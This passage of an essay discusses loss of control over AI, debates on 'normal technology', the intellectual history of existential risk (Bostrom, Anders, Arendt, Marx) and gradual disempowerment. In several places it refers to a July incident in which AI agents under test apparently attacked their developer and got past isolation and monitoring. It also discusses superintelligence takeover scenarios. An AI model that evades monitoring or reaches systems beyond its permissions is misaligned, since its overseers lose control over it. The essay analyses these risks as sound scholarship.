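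The definition also separates losing control of an AI system from losing control of what people care about. A hospital might be able to switch off its diagnostic system at any moment but be unable to treat patients without it. It would then control the system but not, in any useful sense, its own work. Samuel Butler made this kind of complaint about people who could no longer do without their machines. Conversely, if an agent ignores its instructions in a sealed simulation, its makers temporarily lose control of the agent but of nothing else.

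The definition's weakness is its breadth. By this standard, a farmer whose crop fails in a drought has lost some control, because he has not reliably achieved his goal. Chin and his colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. A case of it is therefore not alarming in itself. One also needs to know how bad the loss is and whether people can reverse it, and they cite earlier work by Charlotte Stix and others that proposes severity and persistence as the two scales. The Hugging Face attack was moderately severe for one company and lasted days, while the loss of control that people fear as an existential risk would be severe for everyone and permanent.

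### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people can manage AI without drastic measures. They expected this "normal" technology to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, and as a tool under human control.

Much of their case is that AI will spread slowly. A company can invent a better model in months, but turning it into dependable products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change the way they work. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers first. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals. Institutions would therefore have time to adapt.

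Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that people could control AI systems without making models perfectly obedient. Engineers can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it and install automatic cut-outs, as they do with other machinery. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since few customers want a system that gets out of control. And a system that took its instructions as literally as the monkey's paw would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

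On misuse, they pointed out that a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for. The same persuasive email can be an advertisement or a fraud. They preferred strengthening defences against attacks, such as email filters, to trying to keep capable models from malicious users. They thought that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. This counts against staged access as a permanent policy, but less so against staged access that gives defenders time to repair their software.

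Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 that many doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. They also argued that AI might speed up AI research itself, which takes place inside a few companies that are eager to adopt it. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would then offer little protection.

The July attack gives some support to each side. The agents were being tested inside the company that made them, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy made no difference. The attack also happened at a company with ample money, expert staff and a strong commercial reason to avoid it. But the measures that failed, isolation and monitoring, are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and engineers know how to improve both. The harm was limited, the public found out within days, and OpenAI changed its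 practice, which is how society learned from factory accidents. The incident of 20 September suggests that the learning was incomplete. A better test will be whether such incidents become rarer as the agents become more capable.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that nobody yet knew how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that such systems should not run critical infrastructure or make important decisions on their own. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagreed mainly over how likely that was. Developers have since moved fast enough to make the premise of slow progress harder to rely on, but the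 premise of slow adoption may still be right for most of the economy.

Some critics of AI risk argue instead that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and biased software. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument and find it weak. For instance, they see no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and think the success of ChatGPT more likely caused both. The argument has also become harder to make, because an AI system that breaks into a company is a present harm.

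Institutions can manage AI only if they function, and the evidence from America is not encouraging. The government centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

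More has been happening through agreements with the companies. Six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and on 3 December officials met them to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of the year each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process for ensuring that its models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Unlike the June order, that promise concerns what the models do, whoever is using them. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the accord cannot be legally enforced if a company misses the date.

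## What writers on AI risk took from the older thinkers

Samuel Butler and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping people's control long before any AI company promised to prevent it. Similar ideas alone don't show that these writers, or Marx, Arendt and Anders, influenced today's companies. Two people can have similar ideas without either having read the other, and historians sometimes connect thinkers who had no connection in life.

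### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk studies as a single field to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Most earlier writers had studied one danger at a time, whereas Bostrom considered all existential risks together. Beard and Torres divide the work since then into three overlapping waves, and many researchers have belonged to more than one.

The first wave combined two beliefs. One was a form of utilitarianism on which the world is better the more happy people it contains. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10<sup>23</sup> people per century. The other was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Anyone who holds both beliefs will think it a disaster if humanity survives but never overcomes those limits. Bostrom therefore listed "crunches", in which people live on but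 can never become posthuman, alongside the "bangs" that kill everyone.

A second wave grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. The third wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Earlier researchers usually traced a chain of effects from a single cause, for example from nuclear war to smoke to famine. Those in the third wave pay more attention to global systems and less to ethics.

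### Who cites whom

Beard and Torres place novelists and worried scientists before all three waves, and their influence is easy to show. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and it introduced the Doomsday Clock two years later. Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people might be born if humanity could last another ten million years. Bostrom's calculation about the supercluster takes the same approach on a larger scale. Toby Ord and Dario Amodei borrowed Sagan's image of technological adolescence.

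Butler's influence came through mathematicians. In a 1951 talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control eventually, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would be able to design still cleverer ones. Bostrom quotes Good in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses Turing's remark and Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019).

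Marx, Arendt and Anders rarely appear in writing on AI risk. When Beard and Torres describe the field's forerunners, they mention Bertrand Russell and the little-known John Somerville, who founded a philosophers' organisation against nuclear "omnicide" in 1983, but none of these three. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, found that history and political theory played no prominent part in the field. Researchers also thought that almost no one else had worked on the subject. Hecker quotes Bostrom, who wrote in 2009, more than fifty years after Anders published his book, that recent years had produced only "three serious books and one major paper" on it.

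A later review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) gives some support to this picture. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, selected 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found that few discussed politics, the power of large technology companies or people's ability to shape what happens. The review examined assumptions and did not count citations, so it is better evidence that Marx's questions are missing from these papers than that the papers don't mention him. It also left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place.

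The late translation of Anders's main book helps explain his absence, but Arendt published *The Human Condition* in English and Marx has been available in English for well over a century. The kind of philosophy probably matters more than translation. People who want to add up the value of the future will look for predecessors who did something similar, such as the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Beard and Torres credit him with first pointing out that human extinction would be the greatest crime from a utilitarian point of view.

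Arendt may have had some indirect influence through Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which Beard and Torres include among the works of journalism that helped to build the field. Schell used Arendt's idea of a common world that outlasts each generation to explain what extinction would destroy. Anders received attention only later, from historians including Torres, who discusses him in *Human Extinction* (2023).

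The AI companies' connection to the atomic scientists and computing pioneers is therefore mostly one of influence, while later scholars drew most of the connections to Marx, Arendt and Anders. Those later connections are still useful, because if Bostrom and Anders reached a similar worry separately, we have slightly more reason to take it seriously than if Bostrom had copied Anders.

### Survival as an engineering problem

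Hecker argues that these researchers have repeated a way of thinking that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had already questioned. He starts from their definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. By that definition, giving up technology would be a catastrophe too, because people could never achieve what it would have allowed. Halting technological progress would also be fatal eventually. Hecker quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who writes that without better technology the only question is what will kill us first, perhaps an asteroid, a supervolcano or the ageing sun.

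So people who began by warning about technology conclude that humanity must perfect it. They treat the future as what Hecker calls a "technological optimisation problem", and see politics and ethics as useful only for solving it. Heidegger would have seen this as another attempt at mastery. Hecker agrees with him only in part, because Heidegger took little interest in extinction and left people with nothing to do about it. Hecker finds Arendt and Anders more helpful. Arendt warned against judging human affairs as if from a distant point in the universe, and Anders thought that people who treat technology as a neutral tool end up measuring themselves by it.

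Hecker accepts that the newer writers add something by considering natural dangers. Anders believed that the bomb had put humanity into an age of respite, in which the end could come at any time. But asteroids and volcanoes could always have ended humanity, so people had already been living in such an age without knowing it. Technology might rescue them from these dangers, so it is harder to regard technology only as a threat.

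Hecker sees the old concerns most clearly in fears about AI. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which turns the whole earth into them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that such a machine could destroy people without hating them, because they are "made out of atoms" that it could use for something else. To Hecker, this is Heidegger's fear in technical language. Heidegger thought people were coming to see everything as stock, and AI researchers fear a machine that would treat everything that way. The researchers also have to give up the idea that technology is neutral, since a machine that acts on its own is no longer just a tool. Hecker adds that before engineers can give a machine human values, they must get it to recognise human beings as more than patterns of matter.

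Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that a well-designed superintelligence could remove most other existential risks. Hecker compares it to an artificial Atlas, the titan who holds up the sky, because it would take over a responsibility that Anders thought people could never give up. But he thinks that saving humanity this way would also end it, because the world that followed would be posthuman.

The two fears are similar, but the reasons behind them differ. Heidegger was describing how people see the world. Bostrom relies on the argument that a machine may seek resources whatever its goal is. Someone can accept that argument and still see nothing wrong with how people look at rivers. The comparison is also partly out of date, because it was natural in 2018 to imagine a machine that began with raw data and had to learn what a person was. Today's language models learn from human writing and can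 easily tell a person from a heap of atoms, though nobody can yet guarantee that they will act accordingly.

### Does a practical field need philosophy?

Researchers can answer that their task is to keep humanity alive, which they can do without settling what technology or humanity really is, just as a fire brigade can put out a fire without a theory of the good life. Hecker rejects this answer. He thinks it would be a mistake to put off such questions until engineers can remake human beings, because treating technology as a neutral tool already distorts how people think about what they want. His argument will mainly convince readers who at least partly accept Heidegger's account of technology.

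Bostrom's definition provides a better reply. Suppose that a permanent ban on superintelligent AI would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, but would have a one in five chance of permanently closing off the posthuman future that Bostrom hopes for. Anyone concerned only with extinction should support the ban, but by Bostrom's definition the total risk would rise from 10 to 24 per cent. The comparison with the fire brigade therefore works for extinction but not for lost potential, because what governments should do then depends on what is worth saving.

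In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods report that they have never seen anyone in the field of existential risk discuss what "existential" means. For existential philosophers such as Søren Kierkegaard and Simone de Beauvoir, to exist is to live with risk and death and to have to make sense of one's life under those conditions. Bostrom, by contrast, treats mortality as a problem to solve. Friedrich Nietzsche also wrote about extinction. In an 1873 essay, he imagined clever animals on a remote star who invented knowledge and died when the star cooled.

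The complaint about the word "existential" is weak, because using the same adjective as a school of philosophy doesn't oblige anyone to discuss that school. Schuster and Woods have a stronger point about who suffers. They think reducing existential risk makes sense only when it means confronting particular injustices such as racism and economic oppression. It is reasonable to ask who is most exposed to a disaster, since totals don't show this. But a search for dangerous asteroids protects people whether or not it confronts any injustice. Schuster and Woods admit that existential philosophy alone will not prevent catastrophes. They suggest that preventing war may take some kind of planetary government, which is roughly what Bertrand Russell concluded in 1924.

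### Anders in English

The University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's translation of Anders's main work in 2025. Dawsey (2026) writes in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that English-speaking readers once knew Anders mainly through his famous friends and relations, but that he has become a frequent reference over the past decade, partly because of AI.

Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, an essay from a symposium on Anders, applies his idea of Promethean shame to the AI industry. People who measure themselves by AI's standards of speed, scale and efficiency will always fall short, and may come to see their own judgement as out of date. The essay quotes Amodei's hope for an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" and suggests that shame may have led people to try to build thinking machines. It gives no evidence that the builders felt ashamed,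 and curiosity and money explain their work at least as well. The essay is more convincing about responsibility. A manager who lets a program reject job applicants may feel that he hasn't decided anything himself.

Dawsey admires Anders but objects to him on Marxist grounds. Anders wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and he blamed mechanisation rather than capitalism. Dawsey asks where profit and competition fit in this account, and who is supposed to resist the machines. Marx's answer was the workers, but Anders could not give it because he thought factories taught them to obey.

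Anders was right about the bomb, which would kill owners and workers alike. AI is different because companies sell it, and buyers want it partly because it can do paid work more cheaply than people. It matters a great deal who owns it, even if an accident could harm everyone.

### Capital, work and free time

Recent Marxist writers on AI begin with ownership. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that AI imitates the way people organise work more than it imitates the brain. One of his examples is Charles Babbage, who designed his calculating engines with the division of labour in mind. French officials had already split the production of mathematical tables into steps simple enough for people with little training, and Babbage saw that a machine could do them too. Language models fit this pattern fairly well. They learn from what millions of people have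 written, mostly without payment, and companies can then sell them as a cheaper substitute for writers. Marx described workers in much the same position, whose own product became capital that somebody else used to command them.

But workers have some power as long as employers need them. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the studios agreed, among other things, not to require them to use AI. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider whether capitalism could eventually do without human workers altogether, in which case strikes would no longer work.

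Losing one's work to a machine might also be liberating. Most people avoid dull work when they can, although Marx put productive activity at the centre of human nature. Pacific sailors once navigated by the stars and ocean swells. Losing that skill was sad for those who had it, but it didn't make their descendants less human. If AI takes over routine writing, people may have more time for thinking, friendship and play.

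Whether they do will depend on who benefits. A washing machine frees a woman who owns one, but a washerwoman may lose her income. Some people who label data for AI companies earn very low wages in poor countries, and they are unlikely to be the first to enjoy more leisure. Marx was less attached to work than this criticism suggests. In the third volume of *Capital*, he wrote that real freedom begins only where labour out of necessity ends, and that a shorter working day was its basic condition.

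### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how everyone could lose out, possibly including the owners. Kulveit and his colleagues work on AI safety and don't use the word alienation. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. AI could gradually replace people in most of these roles by being cheaper or better, and any company or country that refused to use it would fall behind its rivals.

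Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have fewer ways to make them do so. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that earned most of their money without workers could use it to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. In the end people might permanently lose their influence over their own future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if no machine had ever disobeyed an order.

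Oil-producing countries offer some evidence for the argument. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens, and many are autocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. Pensioners are a harder case, since rich democracies spend heavily on them although few still work. Kulveit could reply that pensioners vote, and that younger people whose work still matters expect to grow old themselves. These cases make the argument plausible, but they do not show that AI will replace nearly all human labour, or that voters would fail to act in time.

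If Kulveit is right, people would be alienated in the broad sense, because they would no longer govern institutions they had created. The idea fits Marx's account less well. Three of his four aspects of alienation concern a worker's product, activity and powers, and people who no longer work cannot lose control of their work. Marx also insisted that the alien power over the worker must be another person. If a few owners kept control of the machines, he could call the result an extreme form of class rule. But Kulveit and his colleagues think the owners might lose control as well. Marx's description of competition helps explain how owners could lose control, but not how nobody could end up in charge.

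*Gradual Disempowerment* also doesn't depend on Anders's Promethean gap. People might foresee the outcome clearly and still continue because each would lose too much by stopping first. Promethean shame could make them more willing to hand decisions over to AI, but its low price would be enough. The closest match is the title of Anders's book, *The Obsolescence of Man*, since people do become obsolete in the paper's scenario.

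Arendt may be closer still. Political Theology Network quotes her view that totalitarianism aims at "a system in which men are superfluous". In Kulveit's account, many separate decisions to save money could produce this without anyone intending it. People would have to protect their influence while institutions still needed them, because afterwards they would have little bargaining power.
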